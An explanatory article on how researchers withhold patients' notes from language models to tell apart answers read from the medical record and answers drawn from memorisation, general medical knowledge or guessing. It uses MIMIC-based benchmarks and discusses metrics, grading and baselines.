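# Withholding clinical notes to test whether language models answer from memory or from the record

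## Where a model's answer about a patient can come from

Clinical question answering is the task of answering a question about a patient from that patient's medical record. Most research on the task now uses large language models. The model receives the patient's notes along with the question and writes an answer, but it can answer correctly without using the notes. To check for this, researchers remove some or all of the notes and ask the same questions again. The change in score gives a first estimate of how much the notes contributed.

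### Models, prompts and notes

A language model continues a text one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time, using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The finished model keeps the weights but not the training data. Whatever it can produce from the weights alone, with no document in its input, is its parametric knowledge. Developers of medical models often train them further on medical literature or hospital notes.

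The prompt is the text that the model receives when it is used. For a question about a patient, it usually contains instructions, the notes (the supplied context) and the question, sometimes with a list of answer options. The instructions are often meant to confine the model to the notes. A prompt in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), an entry to a shared task on answering patients' questions from excerpts of their records, instructs the model to use only facts that the excerpt supports, to add no outside medical knowledge and not to speculate. Such an instruction is sensible, but it doesn't remove anything from the model's weights, and a fluent answer looks much the same whether or not the model complied.

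Hospital notes come in several kinds. When a patient leaves, a clinician writes a discharge summary, a long narrative of why the patient came in, what happened and what should follow. A radiology report describes a scan, usually under fixed headings. Progress notes and nursing notes follow the stay day by day or shift by shift. *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has 962 questions based on a hospital database in which the average patient had 2.3 discharge summaries, totaling around 8,000 tokens. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) added each patient's other notes, and its longest record ran to about 131,000 tokens, the length of a book. A clinician who first meets a patient at a readmission has little time to read that much, which is the main reason for wanting a machine to do it.

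### Four ways to the same answer

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send blood clots to the brain. She goes into hospital with pneumonia. A month later, another doctor asks the model, "Which blood thinner did this patient go home on for her atrial fibrillation?" The discharge summary lists apixaban, and the model answers "apixaban".

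The model may have taken the word from the medication list in the prompt, as the doctor assumes. This is usually called grounding, which means that the supplied text supports the answer and the model derived the answer from it.

Or the developers may have trained the model on this discharge summary. The model might then have memorized enough of it to produce "apixaban" even without the note in the prompt.

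A model's answer can also come from general medical knowledge. Guidelines recommend apixaban and closely related drugs over the older drug warfarin for most people with atrial fibrillation, so a model can use that knowledge to infer the drug from the question.

Finally, the model may have guessed the most likely word. "Apixaban" appears very often near "atrial fibrillation" and "blood thinner" in recent American medical text, so a model could guess it without knowing any pharmacology. There is no sharp line between guessing and medical knowledge, but a small change to the question can distinguish them. If the doctor mentions that the patient has a mechanical heart valve, a model using medical knowledge should answer warfarin, because apixaban and related drugs are unsafe with such valves. A model guessing from word frequency may well still answer apixaban.

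The answer looks the same whichever of the four sources it comes from, and one answer can draw on several. If the note reads "Eliquis 5 mg BID", the model needs outside knowledge to recognise a brand name for apixaban and an abbreviation for "twice a day". This knowledge is useful for interpreting the note, but it becomes a problem when the model uses it instead of the note.

One way to find out where an answer came from is to ask the model. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) followed each of 8,036 multiple-choice questions about discharge summaries with a second question about which sections of which notes supported the answer. Across 24 models, accuracy averaged 22 percentage points lower on these source questions. GPT-5.4 got 98.3% of the content questions and 88.4% of the source questions right, while Ministral 3B, a small open model, got 83.0% and 44.8%. So models often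 answer correctly but misidentify the supporting sections. However, the gap does not measure how many answers came from somewhere other than the notes. Some wrong options were near misses, such as the right sections plus a superfluous one, and a model could choose one of these even after using the right passage. A model may also answer from general knowledge and then find a passage that fits.

Perhaps the doctor needn't care where a correct answer about this woman came from, but she will use the system for another patient tomorrow, and today's answer is reassuring only if the model reached it in a way that will work for that patient too. The next patient may have a mechanical valve that is mentioned only in the notes and not in the question. Or the medication list may be missing from the file, in which case the right reply is that the notes don't include this information. Or the same woman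 may return with a bleeding stomach ulcer, after which her doctors stop the apixaban; a model that repeats last year's summary from memory then names a drug that could harm her. Reading the record handles all of these cases, while the other three sources produce wrong answers that sound normal. An average score can easily hide these failures, since most patients with atrial fibrillation are ordinary and a model that always gives the usual answer will do rather well, even though the doctor consults the record to find the exceptions.

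### General knowledge and memorisation

General medical knowledge and the memory of a particular note are both stored in a model's weights, so removing the note from the prompt removes neither. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between them with tuberculosis. A model should infer the disease for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not infer it for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that person had tuberculosis in the training data. Strictly, memorisation means only the second case, in which the model recalls specific training text or the facts of a specific record. The paper studies models of coded medical events, not written notes, but the same distinction applies.

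Many papers use "memorisation" more broadly. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply it to any recall or regeneration of content from a model's medical training. They divide the results into beneficial (such as clinical guidelines), uninformative (such as stock disclaimers) and harmful (such as sensitive patient details). Much of the beneficial category is what a clinician would call medical knowledge. AlMannaa and colleagues go further and use a model's score with no notes in the prompt to measure how far it has memorised them. That score combines recall of the notes, medical knowledge and lucky guesses.

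The strict sense does allow a measurement, at least in principle. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen that sum, so producing a string is no proof of having stored it. Their remedy is to compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general patterns in the data, and to count only what the trained model has beyond the reference. For a text x, with p the probability that each model gives it, their estimate comes to:

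memorised bits = log₂ [ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ]

Suppose the trained model and the reference model both give "apixaban" a probability of one half where it appears in the woman's discharge summary. The ratio is 1 and the memorised information is zero bits, because anyone who knows medicine might have written that word. Now suppose the summary also records an odd laboratory value, to which the reference model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model 9 in 10. The ratio is 900, or nearly ten bits, and general knowledge does not explain it. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference model, though. If the reference model had also memorised the note, it would give the value a similarly high probability, and the measure would miss the memorisation.

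*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in general-purpose language models, finds no clear line between memorisation and generalisation and works with an intuitive notion instead. The line is especially hard to see in medicine because so much of a record can be predicted from the rest. In one case that Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged, the prompt described a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. They saw no relevant cue in the prompt, but falls are a weak sign of heavy drinking, and the prediction could reflect that pattern just as well as a memory of the person. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* that, because clinical events are correlated, an accurate continuation of a patient's history is compatible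 both with recall of that patient and with common patterns of care.

### Exam questions and record questions

Tests of medical ability in language models began mostly with examinations. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) used the three standard question sets: MedQA, from the US medical licensing examination; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance examinations; and PubMedQA, which asks about the abstracts of research papers. None of them requires a patient's record. A MedQA item may describe a patient, in some 117 words on average, but the patient is fictional and the question contains all the relevant details, so the model has to supply only the medical knowledge. Models have had a lot of that knowledge for years. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA, where the passing mark is 60%. Examinations are meant to measure this general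 knowledge, but when a question is about a real patient's notes, a model may use it to reach the right answer without relying on the notes.

Kweon and colleagues contrast a general question, what the treatment is for adenomyosis (a disorder of the womb), with a question about how a patient's dose of nitroglycerin changed between two visits. Only the patient's record can answer the second. To build their benchmark, EHRNoteQA, they had GPT-4 draft questions from real discharge summaries, and three clinicians reviewed and corrected the questions. They also had clinicians grade models' answers to a separate set of questions from clinicians. The ranking of models on EHRNoteQA agreed fairly well with the ranking from these grades (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than the rankings from other benchmarks did.

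A question about a patient's record can sometimes be answered without it. One example question in EHRNoteQA is what treatment a patient received for cellulitis of the breast, a bacterial skin infection, and most doctors would say "antibiotics" without opening the file. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their questions, to avoid any that medical knowledge alone could answer. One can check whether a set of questions follows such a rule by asking them without the notes.

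### MIMIC

Nearly all record-based benchmarks in this field draw on MIMIC, a family of databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the older version, which is still widely used. It covers intensive-care patients and includes notes by the staff who looked after them. Nurses usually wrote one for each eight-hour shift, according to *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which holds data on adults who came to the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019, including their laboratory results, prescriptions and diagnoses. The free text is in a companion collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson,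 Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which has 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports but no progress notes. A benchmark that uses it therefore tests mainly how well a model handles accounts that clinicians wrote after the stay.

Before release, the MIMIC team replaces each name, place and other identifier with three underscores. It also shifts all of a patient's dates by an amount specific to that patient, which preserves the intervals between events but can put an admission in the year 2150. A separate table gives the true period to within about three years. Because the names are gone, a question can identify a particular record only by its clinical details, which makes recall harder to trigger. A guess based on present-day practice can also be badly wrong for the period when the patient was treated, and the shifted dates hide the error. For example, apixaban can't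 be the right answer for a patient with atrial fibrillation whose "2150" was really 2009, because US regulators didn't approve it for that condition until the end of 2012.

Researchers rely heavily on MIMIC because removing identifiers from clinical text is costly and few hospitals share the result. MIMIC is free, but researchers must complete a course on research with human subjects, obtain credentials from PhysioNet (the repository that distributes the data), and sign a data use agreement. All four question sets that AlMannaa and colleagues used come from MIMIC, as do the two by Kweon's and Kim's groups. Findings in this area therefore rest largely on English-language notes from a single American hospital.

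The agreement also affects which models researchers test. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) forbids sharing the data with third parties, including through online interfaces, and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. AlMannaa and colleagues used only such models for this reason. The same restrictions make it less likely that the web text used to train general-purpose models contains MIMIC notes, but they do not rule it out. Some developers have also deliberately trained medical models on the notes, including Me-LLaMA, which Li and colleagues examined for memorised text. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), developers should treat any such model as containing sensitive information and share it only under the same agreement as the notes.

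## How a notes-excluded test is built

### Reading tests without the passage

Researchers were withholding text from question-answering programs before large language models existed. In the 2010s they built large "reading comprehension" datasets, in which a program reads a passage and answers a question about it. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) pointed out that for many of these datasets, nobody had reported how well a program does using only the question or only the passage. They tested three recent programs on altered versions of five popular datasets. For the question-only version, they scrambled the passage. If a program had to pick its answer out of the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words so that it still had something to pick from. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage with its answer and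 attached a random question.

On some of the sets, programs did surprisingly well with little or none of the passage. The Children's Book Test gives twenty sentences of a story and asks for the missing word in the twenty-first. When that word was a verb, one program got 55.7% right from the question alone and 52.5% with the story. Programs given only the last of the twenty sentences often did about as well as those given all of them. On other sets, scores fell sharply without the passage. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6% on a set of CNN news stories, whose makers had replaced all names with codes so that knowledge of famous people would not help. On SQuAD, where the program answers by selecting a stretch of a Wikipedia paragraph, the score fell from 79.1 to 4.0. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every new set come with such baselines and with a check on how much of the passage a program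 needs.

*STARC* (2020) removed text more selectively, using multiple-choice questions for which annotators had marked the part of the passage containing the answer. The language model RoBERTa got about 87% right when it saw only the marked part, 41% when it saw the passage without that part, and 37% with no passage. Random guessing would get 25%. Clinical researchers now remove text in the same ways, using a patient's notes in place of the passage.

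### One question, four prompts

The fullest clinical version is by AlMannaa and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know how well models handle very long records, and whether it helps to search the record first and give the model only the best-matching passages. They included a condition without notes to check for memorisation.

AlMannaa and colleagues started from existing question sets that link each question to a single note or to at most three discharge summaries. In a hospital, nobody knows beforehand which document holds the answer, so they added the patient's other notes from MIMIC. They removed duplicates and some template text, grouped the notes by hospital stay and put them in date order. Then they asked each question under four conditions.

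The invented woman with atrial fibrillation now has four documents in her record. The first is the discharge summary from her pneumonia, which lists apixaban. The others are a chest X-ray report from the same stay, a report on a head scan after a fall some months later, and a discharge summary from the following year, when her doctors stopped the apixaban because of a bleeding ulcer. The question set links the question "Which blood thinner did this patient go home on after her pneumonia?" to the pneumonia summary.

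When all notes are included ("Include All" in the paper), the prompt contains the four documents and the question. The model has to find the right hospital stay and not be misled by the later summary, in which the patient goes home without a blood thinner.

With relevant notes only ("Include Related"), the model receives only the pneumonia summary and just has to find the drug in the medication list.

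The "other notes only" condition ("Exclude Related") removes the pneumonia summary and keeps the other three documents, which may still contain the answer. Radiology reports usually open with the reason for the scan, and this one might read "fall, on apixaban". The ulcer summary also names the drug the doctors stopped.

In the "Exclude All" condition, the model receives the question without any notes. It can reply that it has no record or name the most common drug, which happens to be the right one.

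### The question sets

AlMannaa and colleagues used four sets of questions, and how people wrote the questions affects what a model can do without the notes. In *CliniQG4QA*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had clinical experts work from 36 MIMIC-III notes. The experts could ask anything the note answered, and they saw machine-written questions as suggestions. They wrote 312 of the final 1,287 questions themselves and took the other 975 from the suggestions. The questions are "extractive", meaning that the answer is always a stretch of text in the note.

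For *RadQA*, Soni and Roberts (2022) first showed annotators only the referral, the few lines in which a doctor explains why a patient needs a scan, and had them write down what that doctor would want to know. The annotators then read the radiologist's findings and marked the answers. This order keeps them from reusing an answer's wording in the question, but it also leaves some questions with no answer in the report. AlMannaa and colleagues dropped those questions, so in their version of RadQA "the report does not say" is never the correct reply when the model has the report.

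For *EHR-DS-QA* (Kotschenreuther, 2024), language models wrote 156,599 questions and answers from MIMIC-IV notes. A physician checked 506 of them, and AlMannaa and colleagues kept the 478 that the physician marked correct.

The fourth set is EHRNoteQA, by Kweon and colleagues. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, so researchers can ask it as multiple choice or as an open question. EHRNoteQA includes only patients whose discharge summaries total no more than 7,000 tokens, because few models at the time could take in more than 8,000. The questions draw on all of a patient's discharge summaries. Since MIMIC-IV has no progress notes, the "other notes" for these patients must be almost entirely radiology reports.

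| Question set | Questions used | Patients | Average / longest record, all notes (tokens) | Format | Relevant notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliniQG4QA | 1,287 | 36 | 4,000 / 7,000 | Extractive | One clinical note |
| RadQA | 3,509 | 80 | 6,000 / 14,000 | Extractive | One radiology report |
| EHR-DS-QA | 478 | 70 | 46,000 / 131,000 | Open-ended | A note or discharge summary |
| EHRNoteQA | 962 | 962 | 9,000 / 39,000 | Open-ended and multiple choice | One to three discharge summaries |

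The RadQA figure counts a question twice if both main sections of the report answer it. Even with the added notes, the records in the two extractive sets are short, so most of the evidence on very long records comes from the 70 patients in EHR-DS-QA.

### Models and prompt

All four models are open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Two are general models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. HuatuoGPT-o1 is the 7-billion model with further training in medical reasoning. QwQ is a 32-billion "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Their common ancestry makes it easier to compare sizes and kinds of training. But the four models probably saw much the same text early in training, so if all of them fail to recall MIMIC notes, that would be weak evidence about models from other developers. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026.

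The general models always output the most probable next token. The two reasoning models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, so their scores would vary somewhat between runs.

The sample prompt that AlMannaa and colleagues print for the extractive questions gives the model a chronological list of the patient's notes and a question, and tells it to answer "correctly and shortly" in a single sentence. It does not restrict the model to the record or mention that the record may lack the answer, so a model that names apixaban from general knowledge does not violate its instructions. The prompt in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* forbids outside knowledge and calls for a reply limited to the documented information when the note answers only part of the question.

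### Grading

Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong. For the other formats, the main score comes from an LLM judge, which reads the question, the model's answer and the reference answer and gives a mark s from 1 to 5. AlMannaa and colleagues rescale this mark to 0–1 as (s − 1)/4. For correctness, an answer gets 5 if nothing in it contradicts the reference, even if it adds details, and 1 if it contains no correct claim or fails to answer. The judge also marks completeness (how much of the reference the answer covers) and faithfulness (whether its statements have support).

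The judge does not see the notes. Its instructions for scoring faithfulness let it count established medical knowledge as support, alongside the reference answer, so a well-informed guess can earn full marks. The faithfulness score therefore does not measure grounding, and neither does any other score in the study. The judge is also one of the four models under test, the general 32-billion-parameter model. AlMannaa and colleagues compared it with two other judges before choosing it. The choice of judge affects the scores, since on each open-ended set every pair of judges differed by more than half the scale on at least 236 answers.

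They add several automatic scores. In one, a model estimates whether the reference answer logically implies the given answer. METEOR measures how much the wording of the two answers overlaps, and BERTScore uses a clinical language model to compare the meanings of their words. A ten-point difference on one scale can't be compared with a ten-point difference on another. For example, on the open-ended EHRNoteQA questions without notes, the general 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.7 out of 100 for correctness but 67 out of 100 on BERTScore, because two short medical sentences resemble each other even when one is wrong.

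To check whether a difference could be an accident of which questions are in the set, AlMannaa and colleagues used a paired bootstrap test. From a set of n questions, a program draws n at random, with replacement, so that some questions appear twice and others not at all. It keeps the scores of both systems on each question it draws and compares the two averages. After 5,000 such draws,

p = (number of draws in which system A's average is not higher than system B's) / 5,000

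and they call A's advantage significant if p is below 0.05. "A" and "B" can be two models in the same condition or one model in two conditions. Keeping the scores in pairs makes the test more sensitive, since a hard question tends to lower both.

The test treats the questions as independent, but they aren't entirely independent. EHR-DS-QA has about seven questions per patient, and one confusing record can cause errors on all of them. Sampling whole patients instead of single questions would probably make the results less certain. A small p-value shows only that a difference would likely persist with other questions of the same kind, and doesn't help explain it.

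### What the differences measure

Write S for the average score of one model on one set of questions, on a single scale. Four differences are of interest:

Context lift = S(all notes) − S(no notes)

Value of the remaining record = S(other notes only) − S(no notes)

Contribution of the relevant notes = S(all notes) − S(other notes only)

Cost of distraction = S(relevant notes only) − S(all notes)

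Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right with no notes, 48 with all notes except the relevant ones, 85 with all notes and 88 with only the relevant notes. The context lift, which is the gain from no notes to all notes, is 45 points. The other notes account for 8 of these points and the relevant notes for 37; the two always add up to the lift. Distraction from the other notes lowers the score by 3 points, from 88 to 85.

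Context lift isolates the effect of the notes only if the two prompts are otherwise identical and the model treats the request the same way in both cases. The score without notes also limits how large the lift can be. QwQ chose the right option for 59% of the multiple-choice questions without notes, so its lift there could not have exceeded 41 points, however well it used the notes. A model that knows less medicine has more room to improve, so a larger lift doesn't necessarily mean that it uses the notes better. The average also hides changes in opposite directions. On 100 questions, a lift of 45 points could mean that adding the notes corrected 45 answers, or that it corrected 55 and made 10 right answers wrong. Counting the answers that changed in each direction would distinguish these cases without further testing.

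To treat the score without notes as a sign of memorisation, one must also assume that the question gives nothing away and that general knowledge isn't enough to answer it. Question writers can help with the first assumption. Kim and colleagues prohibited questions that presuppose something about their answers, such as one that begins "Given the complicated course", and had the question-writing model turn them into open ones, such as "What did that evaluation show?" EHRNoteQA has no rule this strict. One of its example questions is whether the patient's mitral valve repair was successful, which reveals the operation, and most such repairs succeed.

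The value of the remaining record is meant to show whether background information helps, for example whether a model can work out a treatment from earlier scans. It can show this only if the answer appears nowhere outside the marked notes. In the woman's case, the head scan report and the ulcer summary also name apixaban, so a model can raise this score by copying the drug from either of them without inferring anything. Removing duplicate notes doesn't solve the problem, because clinicians often copy sentences from one note into the next.

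The same copies can also make the contribution of the relevant notes look too small. If the answer survives elsewhere in the record, removing the marked note lowers the score only slightly, and the note looks unimportant even if the model normally reads the answer there. One can also estimate the contribution as S(relevant notes only) − S(no notes), which gives 48 points in the example instead of 37. The two estimates need not agree, because the 48 points are what the relevant notes add to a prompt with no other notes, and the 37 are what they add to an otherwise complete record.

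Calculating cost of distraction requires assuming that the marked notes contain everything needed to answer the question, and that the question has the same correct answer in both conditions. The second assumption fails more often than one might expect. For example, one question in RadQA is "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?" (the outline of the heart on the X-ray). The question is clear when the prompt contains one report, but patients in RadQA have about ten reports each, and with all of them in the prompt it is unclear which X-ray the question refers to. AlMannaa and colleagues describe a similar case in EHR-DS-QA, a question about a patient's "final diagnoses" where three discharge summaries from different stays each list their own. A model that answers from the wrong summary loses points, and the formula counts the loss as distraction even though the ambiguous question caused it.

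All four differences measure how much a score depends on the notes, not how much the model used them. If the model answers "apixaban" under all four conditions, every difference for that question is zero, even though the model may have read the drug from the medication list whenever the list was there.

### Asking about an empty record

In the condition without notes, the prompt still describes a medical record, and the space for it is presumably empty. Someone who sends a request like this has usually forgotten to attach the document, and the helpful reply is to point that out. But the prompt asks for a short, one-sentence answer and doesn't say what to do if the record is missing. The request is especially strange for the extractive questions, because the model is supposed to take its answer from the missing record.

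Two models with equal medical knowledge may score very differently without notes if one replies that it has no record and the other guesses. The score without notes therefore reflects a model's willingness to guess as well as any knowledge it has. The same is true of context lift and the value of the remaining record, the two differences that subtract this score. The other two differences are mostly unaffected because they normally compare prompts that both contain notes.

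A ready-made language model has not been trained to answer without notes, so its score without them may be well below what it could achieve by guessing. Kaushik and Lipton largely avoided this problem because they trained their models on the corrupted data. The models learned to answer as well as they could without a usable passage, and they could not decline to answer. Their question-only scores therefore come close to measuring how well the answers can be guessed from the questions alone.

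A researcher can make the input less strange. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) uses a separate prompt for questions without background text, and its prompt for questions with background text includes a warning that this text "may be empty". A researcher can also fill the record with a different patient's notes, much as Kaushik and Lipton filled the passage with random words. This keeps the prompt's form and length normal, but a model that doesn't detect the switch will answer from the wrong notes and may do worse than if it had guessed. It may be simpler to run the condition without notes twice, once allowing the model to answer "I don't know" and once instructing it to give its best guess. The gap between the two scores would show how much the result depends on how readily the model guesses.

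## What can be guessed from the question and the answer options

Without any notes, the four models that AlMannaa and colleagues tested chose the right option for 51% to 59% of the questions in the multiple-choice version of EHRNoteQA. Each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20%. With all notes in the prompt, the best model reached 91%.

AlMannaa and colleagues call the 59% score strong evidence of memorisation. It is certainly not luck, since with 962 questions chance would move the score by only about three points either way. But a model that has never seen a patient's notes can still score above 20% if the question and answer options contain clues to the answer.

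### How GPT-4 and the clinicians wrote the options

GPT-4 drafted the questions for Kweon and colleagues, along with one right answer and four wrong ones for each. The clinicians who reviewed the drafts changed 338 of the right answers. They also changed 966 of the wrong ones, about a quarter, to make them more plausible. Some of GPT-4's original wrong answers contradicted basic medicine, and others mentioned things that were not in the summaries.

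The clinicians had the summaries in front of them as they worked, which let them check that an answer was correct but made it hard to notice when someone who hadn't read the summary could guess it. Suppose a question asks how doctors treated the invented woman's pneumonia. The right option is "ceftriaxone and azithromycin, with a switch to tablets before discharge", and GPT-4's wrong options are surgery, an antifungal drug, inhaled steroids and no treatment. A clinician would make the question harder by replacing these with other antibiotics. But a model with medical knowledge may still pick ceftriaxone and azithromycin because hospitals so often use them together for pneumonia. It may also pick that option because only that option mentions a switch to tablets, a detail that a question writer might copy from the record without inventing a similar one for each wrong option.

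A model could guess the answers to many EHRNoteQA questions this way. About 64% of the questions concern treatment, and many diseases have a standard treatment. Other examples in the paper ask for the first symptom of a patient's heart attack (usually chest pain) and how much weight a patient may put on the leg after a knee replacement (usually "as tolerated"). Questions about vital signs, such as the range of a patient's blood pressure during the second stay, are harder to guess, but they make up only 3% of the set.

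A model can raise its score by ruling out wrong options, even if it isn't sure of the answer. If it rules out two on every question and picks at random from the other three, it will score 33% on average. If it rules out three, it will score 50%, which is close to what the two smaller models got.

### Correcting for chance

Test designers often correct a multiple-choice score for blind guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with a probability c of being right. Its score is then S = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives:

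k = (S − c) / (1 − c)

The reasoning model QwQ had the highest score without notes, 59.24%. Corrected for a chance baseline of 20%, its score is (0.5924 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.49. The corrected score is 0.48 for the general 32-billion-parameter model and 0.39 for each of the two smaller models.

The correction removes only blind guessing, so QwQ's corrected score doesn't show that it remembered the answers to half the questions. What remains may come from memory, medical knowledge, or clues in the options, and the formula doesn't separate these sources. The score isn't even a reliable count of the answers the model knew. A model that always rules out three wrong options and guesses at random between the other two gets a corrected score of 0.375 without knowing any of the answers.

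The formula gives an upper limit for memory. If QwQ did at least as well as chance (c = 0.20) on the questions whose answers it had not memorised, then it had memorised the answers to at most 49% of all the questions. The limit falls quickly as the model gets better at guessing. If knowledge and clues alone would let it answer 50% correctly (c = 0.50), the limit is 18%, and if they would let it answer 59% correctly, the limit is zero. The case for memorisation therefore depends on how well a model could do on these questions if it had never seen the notes, which AlMannaa and colleagues did not measure.

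### The same questions without options

The models scored close to zero without notes when they had to write their own answers to the EHRNoteQA questions. The table compares both versions of EHRNoteQA with EHR-DS-QA. The open-ended figures are averages of the LLM judge's marks on a scale from 0 to 100, not percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | EHRNoteQA, multiple choice: no notes / all notes (% right) | EHRNoteQA, open-ended: no notes / all notes (judge's score) | EHR-DS-QA, open-ended: no notes / all notes (judge's score) |
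|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.5 / 78.8 | 9.7 / 70.5 | 24.8 / 62.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 7 billion | 51.1 / 78.9 | 7.9 / 72.6 | 26.7 / 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 58.3 / 91.0 | 0.7 / 67.9 | 20.2 / 57.2 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 59.2 / 89.3 | 2.7 / 75.5 | 24.2 / 57.7 |

QwQ chose the right option for 59% of the questions but scored only 2.7 when it had to write the answers itself. If it had memorised the notes behind half of these questions, it should have been able to state many of the answers. The smaller models did worse than QwQ with options and somewhat better without them, but still scored below 10.

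This is good evidence that the options matter, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and a model might likewise give a higher probability to an option taken from a note it was trained on. The open-ended scores may also understate what the models could have guessed, because a model can reply that it has no record, whereas a list of five options encourages it to pick one. Still, a score that almost vanishes without the options is weak evidence that the models remembered the notes.

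On EHR-DS-QA, the same models scored between 20 and 27 with neither notes nor options. One likely reason is that many of its questions have a usual answer. AlMannaa and colleagues mention a question about a patient's blood pressure at discharge, where "about 120 over 80" is a sensible guess because doctors rarely send patients home with an alarming blood pressure. They also mention one about the drug for a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and almost everyone with such a clot gets a blood thinner. Another of their examples from the open-ended sets asks whether a procedure had any complications, and the usual answer is no.

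The marking scheme also helps, because an answer with at least one correct claim gets 2 of 5 marks, which becomes 25 on the rescaled range. A model could therefore average 25 by getting one thing right in every answer and never answering a question fully, or by answering a quarter of the questions perfectly and failing the rest. The average doesn't distinguish between the two. EHRNoteQA's lower scores can't be explained only by the fact that its questions often ask for several things at once, such as the causes of a patient's shortness of breath and how doctors managed them, since one correct claim would earn the same 25 points there.

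### UN reports and research articles

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much a score without the source text depends on the kind of question. Neither uses patient notes.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, asked 12 models about details in long United Nations reports. Average accuracy fell from 0.73 with the report to 0.31 without it. The questions have four options, so chance is 0.25. Corrected for guessing, the score without the report is only 0.08. Without the text, models could still answer questions about well-known facts, such as the target year of 2030 for malaria, but they failed on details specific to a report. For the year an initiative started, the response was 2030 instead of 2016, apparently from the UN's well-known 2030 Agenda. When a report named two obstacles, the response was "many".

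Scores without the document were far lower on the UN reports than on the hospital notes in EHRNoteQA, which is some evidence against the memorisation explanation. If these scores mainly measured memory of the document, one would expect the opposite, because UN reports are on the public web, where anyone who collects training data can find them, while MIMIC notes are available only under a data use agreement. The 12 models also include some, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, that are much stronger than those AlMannaa and colleagues used. The scores on the UN reports were most likely lower because a year or a count is harder to guess than the treatment for a common disease. The two sets differ in many other ways, so this uncontrolled comparison is only an indication.

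In *EPIQAL*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions about research articles on tropical diseases. One subset covers facts stated in the article, and another covers conclusions that require several steps of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.926 on the factual questions with the article and 0.023 without it. On the reasoning questions, its score fell only from 0.703 to 0.538 without the article.

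Some of the factual answers may be guessable despite the first drop. A model that ticked one option at random would have scored 0.31, so DeepSeek can't have been guessing on most of these questions. Under the instructions, a question could have one, several or no correct options, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct set exactly, so DeepSeek could score near zero by leaving most questions blank. One of the published factual questions is which measure the World Health Organization recommends for judging deworming drugs, and a model with broad training data can answer that without the article.

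The reasoning questions are easier to answer from general knowledge because the right option states an implication rather than a detail. For example, one question asks what feature of the immune response in the brain most strongly distinguished dogs that survived rabies from those that died. The right option is that antibodies were present in the fluid around the brain, "indicating immune effector entry into CNS" (the central nervous system). A model with some knowledge of immunology might well choose it. It is also the only one of the five options that includes an explanation, which could be a clue.

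Not every model depended on the article for such questions. In a repeat run, GPT-5-mini scored 0.502 on the reasoning subset with the article and 0.477 without it. Wei and colleagues say their tests can't show whether the scores come from clues in the question and options or from knowledge in the model's weights.

### Measuring the guesswork

Several further tests can estimate how well a model would do if it had never seen the notes.

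One test gives the model the options without the question. If it still picks the right option more often than chance, then either the wording gives the answer away or the right option describes something more common than the others. Wei and colleagues ran this test on four models, and none did better than a random pick on any subset. They concluded that the options alone do not reveal the answers. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because most of the scores were well below chance. They were close to zero on the factual questions and between 0.00 and 0.17 on the reasoning questions, where a random pick gets 0.21. A model that had to choose one option would score about 0.21 on the reasoning questions just by guessing. Scores this low suggest that the models often ticked no options or several, so the test can't show how much the options revealed. A fair test would require the model to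 choose exactly one.

A most-frequent-answer baseline always gives the most common answer and needs no language model. If a question set asks which blood thinner each of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation took, and 65 took apixaban, a program that always answers "apixaban" scores 65%. A language model that also scores 65% without notes has shown no evidence of memory, and one that scores 70% with notes beats the program by only five points. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should find the most common answer in a separate group of patients.

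This baseline doesn't work directly for EHRNoteQA, where every question has its own options. But researchers could train a small program on the questions and options for some of the patients, without their notes, and test it on the others, much as Kaushik and Lipton did with their question-only models. If the program has never had access to the test patients' notes, any accuracy above chance must come from patterns in the questions and options.

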